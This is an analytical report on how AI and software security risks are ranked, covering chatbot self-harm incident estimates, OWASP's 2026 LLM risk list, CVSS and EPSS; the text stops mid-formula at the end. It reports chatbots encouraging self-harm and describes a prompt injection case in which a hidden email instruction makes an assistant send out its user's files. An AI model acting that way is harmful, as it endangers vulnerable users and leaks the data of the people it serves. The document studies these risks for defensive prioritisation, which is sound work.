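Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They extended OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, starting from its statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries. The estimate covers bad responses whether or not they led to injury, so dividing 12 by 4 million would not give a reporting rate for injuries.

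The same estimates show that incident counts can mislead about trends. Matching entries in the database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Over that year, the chatbot's estimated rate of bad responses in these sensitive conversations fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of such conversations tripled.

### What a count can show

A count of recorded incidents is most reliable as a minimum. Once a researcher has removed duplicates and checked the allegations, 12 recorded cases mean that at least 12 occurred. If a category has no recorded cases, the harm may be rare or may go unreported.

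A researcher ranking two risks by frequency also needs to know roughly how likely each is to be recorded. The May to July batch had 27 scams and five economic harms, a ratio of 5.4. If a scam is more than 5.4 times as likely to enter the database as an unfair layoff or a price-fixing algorithm, the economic harms were more common. A difference that large seems quite plausible, so the counts alone can't show which was more common. A ratio of several hundred to one between two similarly newsworthy harms would be much stronger evidence.

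Changes in incident counts over time are easier to interpret if reporting habits stay the same, because a constant bias cancels out when a researcher divides one year's count by another's. But media interest in AI has changed a lot, and even a real rise in harm may only reflect wider use of AI.

Counts are even weaker evidence about severity, since one entry can describe one victim or a great many. Using a language model, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the 21 entries on deepfake investment scams covered between 23 and 970,166 cases of harm. The MIT tracker rates severity from 1 to 5, but *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) cautions that these levels only give an order, so the step from 1 to 2 may represent far less harm than the step from 4 to 5. Multiplying counts by average ratings therefore doesn't give expected harm, just as it doesn't with the severity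 scores for software flaws.

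## What happened when a practitioner vote was checked against AI incidents?

In August 2026, OWASP published the first edition of its list of language model risks to use incident records as well as votes. Steve Wilson and Rock Lambros led the project together, according to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026). Their team collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built programs called classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The classifiers found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the records. The final ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to the practitioners' vote and one-quarter to the records.

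According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders told readers that they chose these weights because they consider the list a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They also wanted the data to count enough to move an entry when the vote and the records differed widely. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to affect the decision.

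### What the records and the vote contained

OWASP compared its vote mainly with the flaws that security researchers find and report, and only to a small extent with harm that AI systems have caused. About 95% of the labelled records came from vulnerability databases, and only about 330 came from the database of AI harms. Most accounts of the exercise nevertheless call all 7,714 records incidents.

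It is less clear how many people voted. On its page for the document, OWASP (2026) credits "hundreds" of AI security experts but doesn't give the number of ballots, and some of those experts may have written or reviewed entries without voting. In its September announcement, the project reports over 30,000 members on LinkedIn (OWASP, 2026). Even if nearly a thousand people voted, they would be about 3% of the members.

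Companies could also have missed the new order for a while. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Taiwanese guide to the list, Eric (2026) reports checking OWASP's website on 5 and 12 August. The new document was available on a resources page, but the list's main page still showed the 2025 edition as the latest.

### Where the vote and the records disagreed

Practitioners voted prompt injection first. It would not have made the top ten by raw number of incident records, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti reports that misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records.

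The vote and the records matched well on sensitive information disclosure and on excessive agency, the risk of giving a model more power to act than it needs. Invicti describes disclosure as the only entry with full agreement, but Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said in a comment printed in OWASP's announcement that agreement was clearest on excessive agency.

Invicti, Infosecurity Magazine and CyberSaint describe the two orderings in words without listing every rank, but the two large differences still limit how high the rank correlation could be. Suppose voters chose among 12 candidates, as they did in the last round for the 2025 edition. Suppose also that prompt injection came first in the vote and twelfth in the records, and that misinformation came ninth in the vote and third in the records. Those two risks add 121 and 36 to the sum of squared differences, and the other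 ten add at least 5 because their ranks have to shift to make room. Spearman's rho would then be at most 0.43. More candidates would raise that limit, and further disagreements would lower the actual figure.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, attributes the gap on misinformation to practitioners' focus on attackers. A change in the definition may also have contributed. The 2025 entry was mainly about people trusting fluent but false answers, while the 2026 entry also covers false output that triggers an automatic action, such as a change to a company's software. Voters may have had the older, narrower problem in mind while the classifiers used the wider definition.

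Mend.io goes further and says the records show that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, but a count of records can't show that because it doesn't include costs. Invicti illustrates the danger with an assistant that reports a serious software flaw that doesn't exist, causing an engineer to spend three hours looking for it. If such errors are common, misinformation may deserve a higher rank for frequency but not for expected harm.

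Misinformation's high position is also surprising because a false answer is rarely a software flaw, so most examples should come from the 330 or so records of AI harms, which are only 5% of the total. With 12 categories, a risk with a 5% share could come third only if the top two held at least half of all the records. Otherwise, the classifiers must have filed many software flaws under misinformation, or the team must have given the harm database extra weight. If the classifiers mislabelled software flaws, the voters may have been closer to the truth than the records were.

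The agreement on excessive agency is easier to explain. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a password management company, told ReversingLabs that most language model applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. With more agents in use, there are more opportunities for damage, and more practitioners have to deal with agents. Excessive agency would therefore have risen in both rankings as companies adopted agents, even if each agent was no more dangerous than before.

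### How much the published list changed

The table compares the 2025 and 2026 rankings, which CyberSaint lists side by side. SC Media gives the same 2026 ranking in a summary produced with the OWASP project.

| Entry in 2026 | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 | 9 |
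| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | down 1 | 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 | 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 | 4 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 | down 1 | 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 | 1 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 | 25 |

The squared differences add up to 58, so rho is 1 - 348/990, or about 0.65. Rho measures how stable the list is, not how accurate it is. An identical list in 2026 would have scored 1 even if the 2025 order was badly wrong.

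Improper output handling, in which other software trusts a model's output without checking it, has a large effect on the result. It accounts for 25 of the 58, and rho among the other nine entries is 0.80. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell in the ranking because the risks above it had become more urgent. Its lower rank does not mean that the problem became less dangerous. In the same edition, OWASP also widened the entry to cover more than it did when it ranked fifth.

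Unbounded consumption, in which heavy use exhausts a service or its budget, rose four places, the most on the list. Invicti and whyaiman, in *OWASP Top 10 LLM Security Risks 2026*, both call excessive agency's rise the biggest, but it rose three. Mend.io attributes unbounded consumption's rise to the practitioners' vote, so the largest climb in the first edition to use data seems to have come from the voters. Eilon Cohen of the company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one reason for the concern is that a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, many of which cost money.

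whyaiman also writes that the 2026 edition reordered the list more than any before it. The previous revision in fact changed the order more. Eight entries appear in all three editions. Among these eight, rho was 0.43 between the first list and the 2025 list, and 0.71 between the 2025 and 2026 lists. OWASP had made the earlier, larger change without any incident data.

Misinformation is the clearest case of an entry that rose because of the records and against the vote, but even this rise is uncertain. Lambros and Wilson's separate analysis of the data leaves the last four entries unordered, so misinformation could rank anywhere from seventh to tenth, a range that includes its 2025 rank of ninth. Improper output handling may likewise have fallen by only two places. Rho between the two editions is between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on how the last four entries are ordered.

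### What did OWASP average?

According to ReversingLabs, the 75/25 weighting determined every final rank. But if OWASP used the simplest method, a weighted average of the two ranks, it is hard to see how prompt injection came first.

A risk outside the top ten ranks eleventh at best, so prompt injection would score at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11), where a lower score is better. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti's "fully agree" most naturally means that it was second in both rankings. If so, it would score 2 and take first place. Prompt injection would stay ahead only if the records had a weight below 10%.

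If misinformation ranked ninth in the vote and third in the records, the same method would give it a score of 7.5, close to its published rank of seventh. So an average of ranks could explain one of the two large disagreements but not the other.

An average of scores could explain both. Ranks discard the size of each lead, while scores keep it. Suppose OWASP put the vote and the records on scales from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

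| Risk | Vote score | Record score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 10 | 73.75 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 80 | 50 | 72.5 |

Prompt injection stays first because it won the vote by 15 points. To stay ahead, its lead in the vote had to be more than a third of its 40-point deficit in the records, or about 13.3 points.

ReversingLabs also reports that a quarter of the weight is enough to shift an entry "by a tier", so the team may have grouped the entries into tiers. But averaging the tiers would not keep prompt injection at the top. With four tiers, an entry in the top tier of the vote and the bottom tier of the records would score 1.75, behind any entry in the top tier of both, which would score 1.

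The leaders may also have adjusted the result. According to Invicti, prompt injection kept first place mainly because of the defence effect, which is OWASP's explanation for the low count. That explanation made no difference to the rank if a formula had already put prompt injection first. But if it led the leaders to correct the count or the rank, the published weights did not determine the order on their own, and the data could not have displaced the voters' first choice, however few records there were.

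### The defence effect

The document's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine.

Incident counts can understate a risk when defences stop most attacks. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and 10% of them would succeed against unprotected systems, causing 1,000 harmful events. If defences stop 95% of those, 50 remain, and a researcher who counts only the 50 will underestimate what would happen without protection.

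A company with no defences against prompt injection should plan for an attack rate like the one that produces 1,000 events. A company that already has defences should compare losses from the remaining 50 events with its losses from other risks before it buys more protection. The defence effect is therefore a good reason to keep existing defences, but a weaker reason to buy more.

The explanation also fits incidents better than it fits OWASP's records, most of which are vulnerability reports. Defences stop attacks from succeeding, but they do not stop researchers from reporting flaws. Intense interest in an attack should increase these reports, because it usually leads more people to look for flaws that allow the attack. The defence effect alone therefore doesn't explain why prompt injection had so few records.

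Vulnerability databases might contain few cases for a simpler reason. Developers may never report a weakness that every model shares, whether or not anyone has defended against it. Wilson had already called such databases a poor fit for language models while preparing the 2025 edition. He told ReversingLabs that practitioners once hoped to avoid prompt injection by taking enough care, as they can with database injection attacks, but now consider it unavoidable.

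Wilson also said that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, better models are unlikely to be keeping the incident count down. The protection would have to come from the software around the model, such as limits on which files it can open. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth gave ReversingLabs the example of a fooled agent that can reach only one record instead of a whole database, so the attack does little damage.

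OWASP recommends this approach throughout the 2026 edition, which suggests that many companies have not yet adopted it. Companies without such limits should be suffering successful attacks more often. Invicti adds that attacks hidden in images, audio or video are "mostly undefended". If defences explain the low count, a larger share of attempts should succeed through those channels than through ordinary text. Researchers could check this by recording the channel and outcome of each attempt.

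### Cause, permission or result?

The classifiers may also have labelled many prompt injection attacks as other risks. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten risks in three circles. The outer circle contains ways into a system. The middle circle contains four risks that make an attack worse: excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. The inner circle contains three kinds of final damage.

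One attack can fall in all three circles. In the earlier example, an email with a hidden instruction makes an assistant send out its user's files. The cause is prompt injection, the assistant's excessive permissions make the theft possible, and the result is sensitive information disclosure. If a classifier can give each record only one label and it chooses disclosure, the attack isn't counted under prompt injection. The person who wrote the incident report may not have known about the hidden instruction.

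Some of the findings fit this explanation. Misinformation and sensitive information disclosure, which both ranked high in the records, describe outcomes, while prompt injection describes a cause. But excessive agency also ranked high, and it describes neither the cause nor the final damage. The team could measure the problem by labelling each record with every entry that applies and recounting. If prompt injection rose from outside the top ten to near the top, the labelling would explain most of its original low count.

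Leaving out 1,075 of the 7,714 records (about 14%) for lack of detail may also have affected the team's results. Finding a hidden instruction takes more investigation than noticing leaked files, so reports of prompt injection could be especially likely to lack enough detail.

### What would show whether voters overrate prompt injection?

A low count could mean that defences are working, that voters overrate the danger, or that public databases miss or mislabel the attacks. Evidence from outside those databases could help distinguish these explanations. One useful source is red-teaming, in which a company has people attack its own systems to find weaknesses.

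| Evidence | If defences keep the count low | If voters overrate the risk | If databases miss or mislabel attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempts in company logs | Many, mostly blocked | Few, or few that could do much damage | Many, with a number of successes |
| Red-team attacks on a copy without defences | Frequent, serious damage | Little serious damage | Frequent, serious damage |
| Red-team attacks with defences on | Little serious damage | Little serious damage | Frequent, serious damage |
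| Companies with weak protection | More losses than similar companies with strong protection | Few losses | Losses in private records that are missing from public ones |

Red-team results would be most useful if the testers attacked the same system with and without its defences. If the defences greatly reduced the damage, that would show they work. Researchers would also need logs of real attempts to find out whether criminals are trying to carry out such attacks. Those logs will greatly overstate the number of attacks if the filter counts every odd request as one.

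OWASP's explanation depends on spending, which is weaker evidence because companies spend heavily both on risks that are dangerous and on risks they wrongly believe are dangerous. Spending would be stronger evidence if researchers could show that losses fell after it rose, and that they fell less at similar companies that spent nothing.

More than one explanation can be true. For example, defences might halve the number of successful attacks while the classifiers file most of the rest under disclosure. Even then, voters might be right to put prompt injection first, or they might have placed it a few ranks too high, and the available counts are not enough to tell which.

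Invicti and Patel both treat the low count as a sign that the defences are working. This is circular, because the defences are supposed to explain the low count. The count would be just as low if few attackers tried prompt injection.

Used this way, the defence effect could protect any risk that voters favour. They could cite many records as evidence that the risk is serious, or few records as evidence that defences are working. Anyone who wanted to keep improper output handling in fifth place could have made the same argument, since software developers have spent decades learning to check untrusted data before using it. Invicti, Infosecurity Magazine and CyberSaint report that OWASP applied the explanation to prompt injection, which voters had already ranked first, and do not mention OWASP applying it to any other entry.

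OWASP could make the argument fairer by estimating the defensive effort against all ten risks before anyone looks at the incident counts, then applying the same correction to each. This would move a risk up if many attacks were attempted and few succeeded, but not if defensive budgets were large and attempts were few, even if that risk had won the vote.

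## Did earlier security rankings match later breaches?

Practitioners ranked the risks of ordinary software for years before companies sold products built on language models, so there is more evidence about how well those rankings did. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, the model for its AI list, reached its eighth edition in 2025. Security teams also use severity scores that experts assign to decide which individual flaws to fix first. Researchers have compared both kinds of ranking with data on breaches and attacks.

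### OWASP's web list and the breaches of 2016

In *Which of the OWASP Top 10 Caused the World's Biggest Data Breaches?* (2017), the security company Snyk compared the 2013 edition of the OWASP list with large data breaches. It examined the 82 most severe breaches in an index of 1,792 from 2016 and found a published cause for 50 of them.

| Rank in the 2013 list | Entry | Breaches caused, out of 50 |
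|---|---|---|
| 1 | Injection | 4 |
| 2 | Weak authentication and session management | 3 |
| 3 | Cross-site scripting | 0 |
| 4 | Insecure direct object references | 1 |
| 5 | Security misconfiguration | 10 |
| 6 | Sensitive data exposure | 3 |
| 7 | Missing function level access control | 2 |
| 8 | Cross-site request forgery | 0 |
| 9 | Components with known vulnerabilities | 12 |
| 10 | Unvalidated redirects and forwards | 0 |
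| – | Causes outside the list | 15 |

Injection, in which an attacker enters text that a program runs as a command, ranked first but caused only four of the breaches. Components with known vulnerabilities, usually old, unpatched software, ranked ninth and caused 12. Spearman's rho between the ranking and the breach counts is about 0.18, so the ranking was almost useless as a guide to which entries caused the most large breaches.

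Snyk chose one root cause for each breach, using press reports, security research and sometimes social media posts. It warns that most of these sources had no direct contact with the attackers or the breached company. How Snyk sorted the causes also affected the result. Attackers stole the details of 2 million Ubuntu forum users through a known SQL injection flaw, but Snyk counted the breach under outdated components instead of injection because the forum's owner had not installed the patch. If four more of the 12 component breaches also began with injection flaws, counting by type of flaw would give nine breaches for injection and seven for outdated components. Either method is reasonable, because a programmer could have prevented the Ubuntu theft by writing safer code and the forum's owner could have prevented it by installing the patch.

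Snyk also had a commercial interest in the answer, as it openly states, because it sells protection against known flaws in open-source components. But OWASP later moved in the same direction. Its entry for outdated components was still ninth in the 2017 draft, then rose to sixth in 2021 and to third in 2025, after OWASP widened it to cover the whole software supply chain.

OWASP's 2013 list rated each risk by how common it was, how easy it was to exploit and detect, and how much damage it could do. It deliberately left out how likely attackers were to use each one, so it was not a forecast of breaches. A sample of huge data thefts also misses some kinds of harm. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people open, usually harms individual users and rarely exposes a whole database, so its zero in the table doesn't mean it was harmless.

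Injection's rank varies greatly with what people count. *Cigital's Top Web Application Security Vulnerabilities Compared to the OWASP Top 10* (Scambray, 2016) uses over seven years of tests by the security consultancy Cigital and ranks injection 42nd of 161 flaws. The most common finding, a server message that reveals which software the server runs, is a much milder problem. Scambray suggests that Cigital's clients may already have fixed their injection flaws, in which case defences would have lowered injection's rank. He also notes that OWASP never ranked by frequency alone and that Cigital used different testing tools. AuthZed's *Predicting the latest OWASP Top 10 with CVE data* (2025) counts publicly reported flaws from January 2022 to July 2025 and puts injection first. AuthZed, which sells access control software, calls the exercise unscientific.

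James Wickett of the security company Signal Sciences made a broader criticism, claiming that only about 5% to 10% of attacks target flaws on the web list. *Comparing the OWASP Top 10 to the Real-World Top 10* (Chickowski, 2018), published on the blog of another security vendor, Bitdefender, attributes the figure to data that Signal Sciences collected, but doesn't explain what the company counted as an attack or how it matched attacks to the list. A count of attempts also gives heavy weight to automated attacks, since one program can try the same trick on thousands of websites. In Snyk's sample, by contrast, 35 of the 50 breaches (70%) had a cause on the list. Both figures could be right if attacks on listed flaws succeed more often or do more damage than other attacks.

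### Did the voters see risks before the data did?

OWASP now builds the web list mainly from test results and uses a survey of practitioners to fill gaps in those results. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) draws on results for over 2.8 million applications, supplied by security companies and other contributors. For each weakness, OWASP calculates the share of applications that have it at least once. It counts an application with 4,000 instances of a weakness the same as one with four, because automated tools report every instance while human testers tend to report the weakness once. OWASP also uses average scores for how easily attackers can exploit each weakness and how much damage they can do.

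Eight of the ten entries come from the test data, and the survey can promote two others. OWASP gives voters this role because the data are always out of date. Researchers have to discover a new type of weakness, work out how to test for it, and build the test into tools that can check many applications, which can take years. According to the technology company Kapernikov, 221 practitioners answered the 2025 survey.

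Those voters strongly supported the category of software supply chain failures, which includes flawed third-party components and compromised systems for building or distributing software. OWASP ranked it third, although it had the fewest occurrences in the test data. OWASP attributes the low count to the difficulty of testing for such failures, and reports that known flaws in the category had the highest average scores for ease of exploitation and damage. Snyk's breach data also support the voters' choice, since outdated components had caused more of the large 2016 breaches than any other entry. But those breaches happened nine years before the vote, so they show that the voters had good reasons for their choice, not that they could predict later breaches.

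An earlier survey choice allows a better test. OWASP included insecure deserialization in its 2017 list because of its survey, without test data to support it. This flaw occurs when a program rebuilds stored data without checking it, which sometimes lets an attacker run commands. Deserialization ranked fifth among exploited weaknesses in both MITRE's 2024 ranking and its *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses*, though it was only 16th in the general CWE Top 25 in 2024. The voters chose a weakness that attackers were still using heavily seven years later, but attackers may already have been using it at the time of the survey.

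Other survey choices are harder to judge. Voters put server-side request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a server into contacting another system, on the 2021 list, but OWASP merged it into broken access control in 2025, so it no longer has its own rank. Voters have also repeatedly supported an entry on poor logging and alerting, which OWASP expects always to be under-represented in the data. Poor logging rarely lets an attacker in but can prolong a breach, so a count of root causes would miss it even if the voters were right.

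The survey and the data both seem to have helped one risk enter the top ten. Brian Glas, one of the project's leaders, told the news site SecurityBrief that poor handling of errors and other exceptional conditions had been just outside the top ten for several years. In 2025 it had enough support from both to take tenth place.

### Severity scores and exploited flaws

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), developed by FIRST, an association of security incident response teams, scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Expert judgment affects the scores in two ways. An evaluator rates each flaw on several scales, such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much data the attacker could read or change. A formula combines these ratings using weights that the system's designers chose. Changing the formula can shift the scores a lot. OWASP found that impact scores averaged almost 1.5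 points higher under version 3 than under version 2.

Evaluators often disagree as well. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, found that 85% of the evaluators they sampled considered CVSS inconsistent, though 80% still found it useful. For example, one organisation's ratings gave a flaw published in December 2025 a score of 9.9, while the US National Vulnerability Database's ratings gave it 8.8. A company fixing only the top 5% of new flaws would have fixed it based on the first score but not the second. By March 2026, the US government had listed the flaw as exploited.

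CVSS measures the severity of software flaws, but organisations often use it to measure risk. In *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci tested whether the scores match actual exploitation. In medicine, a case-control study compares people who have a disease with similar healthy people to see whether their past exposure to a suspected cause, such as smoking, differs. Allodi and Massacci treated exploited flaws as the patients and high CVSS scores as the suspected cause.

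An earlier version of the study, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), used 49,599 flaws from the national database and 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. These counts give the following rates:

| CVSS score | Flaws in the database | Exploited flaws | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (9 or more) | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| Medium (6 to below 9) | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
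| Low (below 6) | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

High-scoring flaws were about seven times as likely to be exploited as low-scoring ones. But a company that fixed only the high-scoring flaws would have missed more than half of the exploited ones, and over 90% of the flaws it fixed would have had no recorded exploitation.

Allodi and Massacci then drew repeated random samples of flaws that could do the same kinds of damage as the exploited ones. In these samples, attackers had exploited 5% of the flaws with medium or high scores and 1.4% of those with low scores. The researchers concluded that fixing flaws by CVSS score alone reduces risk very little. About 92% of exploited flaws scored 6 or more, but so did about 76% of the flaws without recorded exploitation. The test grouped medium scores with high ones, so it understates how informative CVSS is at the top of the scale, where the exploitation rate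 rises most.

Part of the problem was that CVSS barely distinguished easy attacks from difficult ones. Almost every flaw received between 8 and 10 on the subscore for ease of exploitation, so differences in the final score came mostly from potential damage.

Information about attackers predicted exploitation much better. Criminals sell exploit kits, collections of ready-made attacks, on the black market. Symantec's data showed exploitation of about 76% of the flaws in these kits, compared with 4% of flaws outside the kits that had published demonstration code and 2% of flaws with neither. However, the data largely missed attacks aimed at a single company, and recorded whether attackers had used a flaw but not how often.

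### Predicting exploitation with data

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, but not how much damage an attack would do. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, explain that EPSS uses machine learning on information such as a flaw's age, the software's vendor, online discussion and published attack code. It also uses the CVSS ratings, so its inputs still include human judgment.

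Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, compare rules for choosing which flaws to fix by using two measures:

coverage = exploited flaws that the rule selects / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws that the rule selects / all flaws that the rule selects

A company could get 100% coverage by fixing everything, but its efficiency would be very low. Analysts therefore also report effort, the share of all flaws that the rule selects. The next table uses figures from two pages by Empirical Security, which develops EPSS. One is *Introducing EPSS v4*, from the model's release in March 2025, and the other is a 2026 comparison of CVSS with the company's own products. A random selection would have coverage about equal to effort, so it would score about 1 in the last column.

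| Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency | Coverage divided by effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix flaws with CVSS 7 or more (2026) | 50.5% | 76.8% | 5.1% | 1.5 |
| Fix flaws with CVSS 9 or more (2026) | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% | 2.8 |
| Use EPSS version 4 to get about the same coverage as CVSS 7 or more (2025) | 6% | about 75% | 47% | about 12 |

Earlier versions of EPSS had a similar advantage. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that fixing flaws with a CVSS score of at least 9.1 gave coverage of 33.5% and efficiency of 6.1%, while using version 3 of EPSS gave 90.4% and 24.1%. Version 5 came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, on a scale where a random guess scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1.

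All these results come from the people who build EPSS. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) independently tested EPSS and CVSS against the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. They reconstructed the scores of 38,368 flaws published in 2025 as they stood 30 days after publication, leaving out flaws already in the catalogue. They then used each system to select the top 5%, or 1,919 flaws. Over the next 180 days, the government added 40 of these 38,368 flaws to the catalogue. The EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 and the CVSS selection included five, while a random selection would have included about two.

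Of the 1,919 flaws in the CVSS selection, 1,678 came from a group tied at 9.8, and the researchers broke the tie by choosing the ones published earliest. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the CVSS total only to nine. For flaws from the first three months of 2026, the CVSS selection included four of the 11 that were exploited and the EPSS selection included three, but breaking the ties differently could have given CVSS anything from one to five. With so few exploited flaws, the 2026 result can't show which system was better.

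Both systems missed 21 of the 40 exploited flaws from 2025, so using data did not remove most of the uncertainty. Software companies also lack a complete record of exploitation. Empirical Security finds evidence each month that attackers are exploiting about 12,000 flaws, roughly 5% of those that had scores when it released version 4. The government catalogue listed only 182 of the roughly 39,000 flaws published between June 2024 and June 2025, or about 0.5%. The gap is partly due to older flaws in Empirical Security's collection, but a model's measured accuracy still depends heavily on which record researchers choose.

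### Common flaws and exploited flaws

MITRE's CWE Top 25 also matches exploitation poorly. MITRE produced its list of exploited weaknesses by applying the same formula to the 182 flaws in the government catalogue. The table combines ranks and counts from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) and *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*.

| Weakness | Rank among all reported flaws | Rank among exploited flaws | Exploited flaws |
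|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | outside the top 10 | 4 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | outside the top 10 | 0 |
| Missing authorization | 4 | outside the top 10 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Use after free | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Operating system command injection | 9 | 1 | 20 |

The top four weaknesses on the general list together accounted for 11 exploited flaws, while command injection alone accounted for 20. A year earlier, type confusion, in which a program treats one kind of data as another, ranked second among exploited weaknesses but 39th overall.

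Voters didn't cause these differences, because MITRE uses a formula rather than a vote. The number of times researchers report a type of flaw is an imperfect guide to what attackers use. The catalogue also has gaps. The government is probably less likely to notice an attack on one person's browser than one that takes over a company's server, so cross-site scripting may cause more harm than its seven exploited flaws suggest.

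The way MITRE divides weaknesses also affects their ranks. OWASP groups command injection, SQL injection and cross-site scripting under injection. Combined, those three have up to 31 exploited flaws, more than any single weakness in the table. Injection could therefore deserve first place even if SQL injection alone doesn't belong in the top ten.

### When practitioners were right and the data were wrong

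In 2016, Verizon's annual report on data breaches listed the ten software flaws that the company said accounted for 85% of successful exploit traffic. Two of the ten were versions of FREAK, which lets an attacker force an encrypted connection to use weak encryption. The security company Kenna supplied the analysis, which drew on over 200 million supposedly successful exploits at more than 20,000 organisations.

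*A Note on the Verizon DBIR 2016 Vulnerabilities Claims* (Jericho, 2016) questioned the whole list. The list included flaws in obscure file-transfer programs from around 2001 but none in Adobe Flash or Java. None of the ten appeared on a US government list of 30 heavily targeted flaws. Verizon's team then said some identification numbers in the report were wrong and issued a corrected list, but FREAK still held two places.

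FREAK was an unlikely choice for criminals because other attacks were cheaper and more rewarding. An attacker has to get between a user and a website, and both have to use vulnerable software. *The DBIR's 'Forest' of Exploit Signatures*, by the security research company Trail of Bits, estimates that breaking the weak encryption then cost about $75 per session. The attacker could read that session's traffic but did not gain control of either computer.

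Kenna counted a successful exploit when a scanner found the flaw on a system, an intrusion detector raised an alert for the same flaw, and at least one other sign of a break-in appeared. Trail of Bits argued that harmless activity could meet all three conditions. For example, researchers at the University of Michigan were regularly scanning the whole internet for vulnerable systems. The security consultant Rory McCune then found that a huge spike in Kenna's data on the FREAK vulnerability coincided exactly with the university's scans for it. Another researcher, Rob Graham, pointed out that typical FREAK alerts detect weak encryption on a computer, not an attack.

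Kenna's chief executive admitted that the company had not checked the analysis against its own product, which rated FREAK at only 25 out of 100. Verizon also published an apology, and its 2017 report had no chapter from Kenna.

Trail of Bits first argued that no experienced practitioner believed FREAK was widely exploited. That alone would have been weak evidence, since a whole profession can share a mistake. The critics became convincing when they explained how Kenna's method could produce false results and McCune found a spike that matched the explanation. Trail of Bits also recommended collecting data from security software on the attacked computers, which can show whether an attack succeeded. EPSS added this kind of data in version 4. By then, Michael Roytman, who wrote Kenna's chapter for Verizon, had helped create EPSS.

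### What applies to AI risks

OWASP's AI vote differs from its AI records, but the software evidence makes it harder to blame the voters. Most of those records are reported flaws, and even in ordinary software, where researchers have far more data, reported flaws are a poor guide to what attackers exploit. The Ubuntu breach also raises the same labelling problem as an AI assistant that leaks files after reading a hidden instruction.

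The FREAK dispute suggests how practitioners could defend ranking prompt injection first. They would need to explain exactly how the AI records miss it, then find evidence that would look different if the explanation were wrong. OWASP has offered the defence effect as an explanation, but does not yet have evidence comparable to McCune's match between the spike and the scans.

In the small number of cases here, voters have been better at adding risks that tests miss than at ranking a whole list. Deserialization was a good addition to the 2017 web list, but the full 2013 ranking, which combined data on how common flaws were with experts' estimates of danger, hardly matched the large breaches of 2016. The success of the web survey is weak support for the AI method, because voters can promote only two of the ten entries on the web list but have three-quarters of the weight for every entry on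 the AI list.

AI researchers can't yet copy EPSS, which learns from thousands of exploited flaws with standard identification numbers. OWASP had only a few hundred records of AI harms for its whole list. A software flaw also usually affects particular versions of a product and disappears once patched, whereas prompt injection affects every language model to some degree. Predicting exploitation wouldn't help with harms that happen without an attacker, either.

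## How accurate are experts who put probabilities on risks?

AI researchers have too few incident records to train a model like EPSS, but they can ask experts for probabilities instead of votes. If an expert makes enough forecasts, such as a 10% chance of a particular attack next year, researchers can compare them with what happened. They can't do this with votes, because a voter who ranks prompt injection first makes no claim that later events could contradict.

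### Calibration and the Brier score

An expert is well calibrated if events happen as often as the expert's probabilities imply, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Being well calibrated doesn't require much knowledge. If two out of ten possible incidents happen in a typical year, an expert can give each a 20% chance and be well calibrated without any idea which two to expect.

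The Brier score also rewards experts for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For each event, it squares the difference between the stated probability, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average over all n events:

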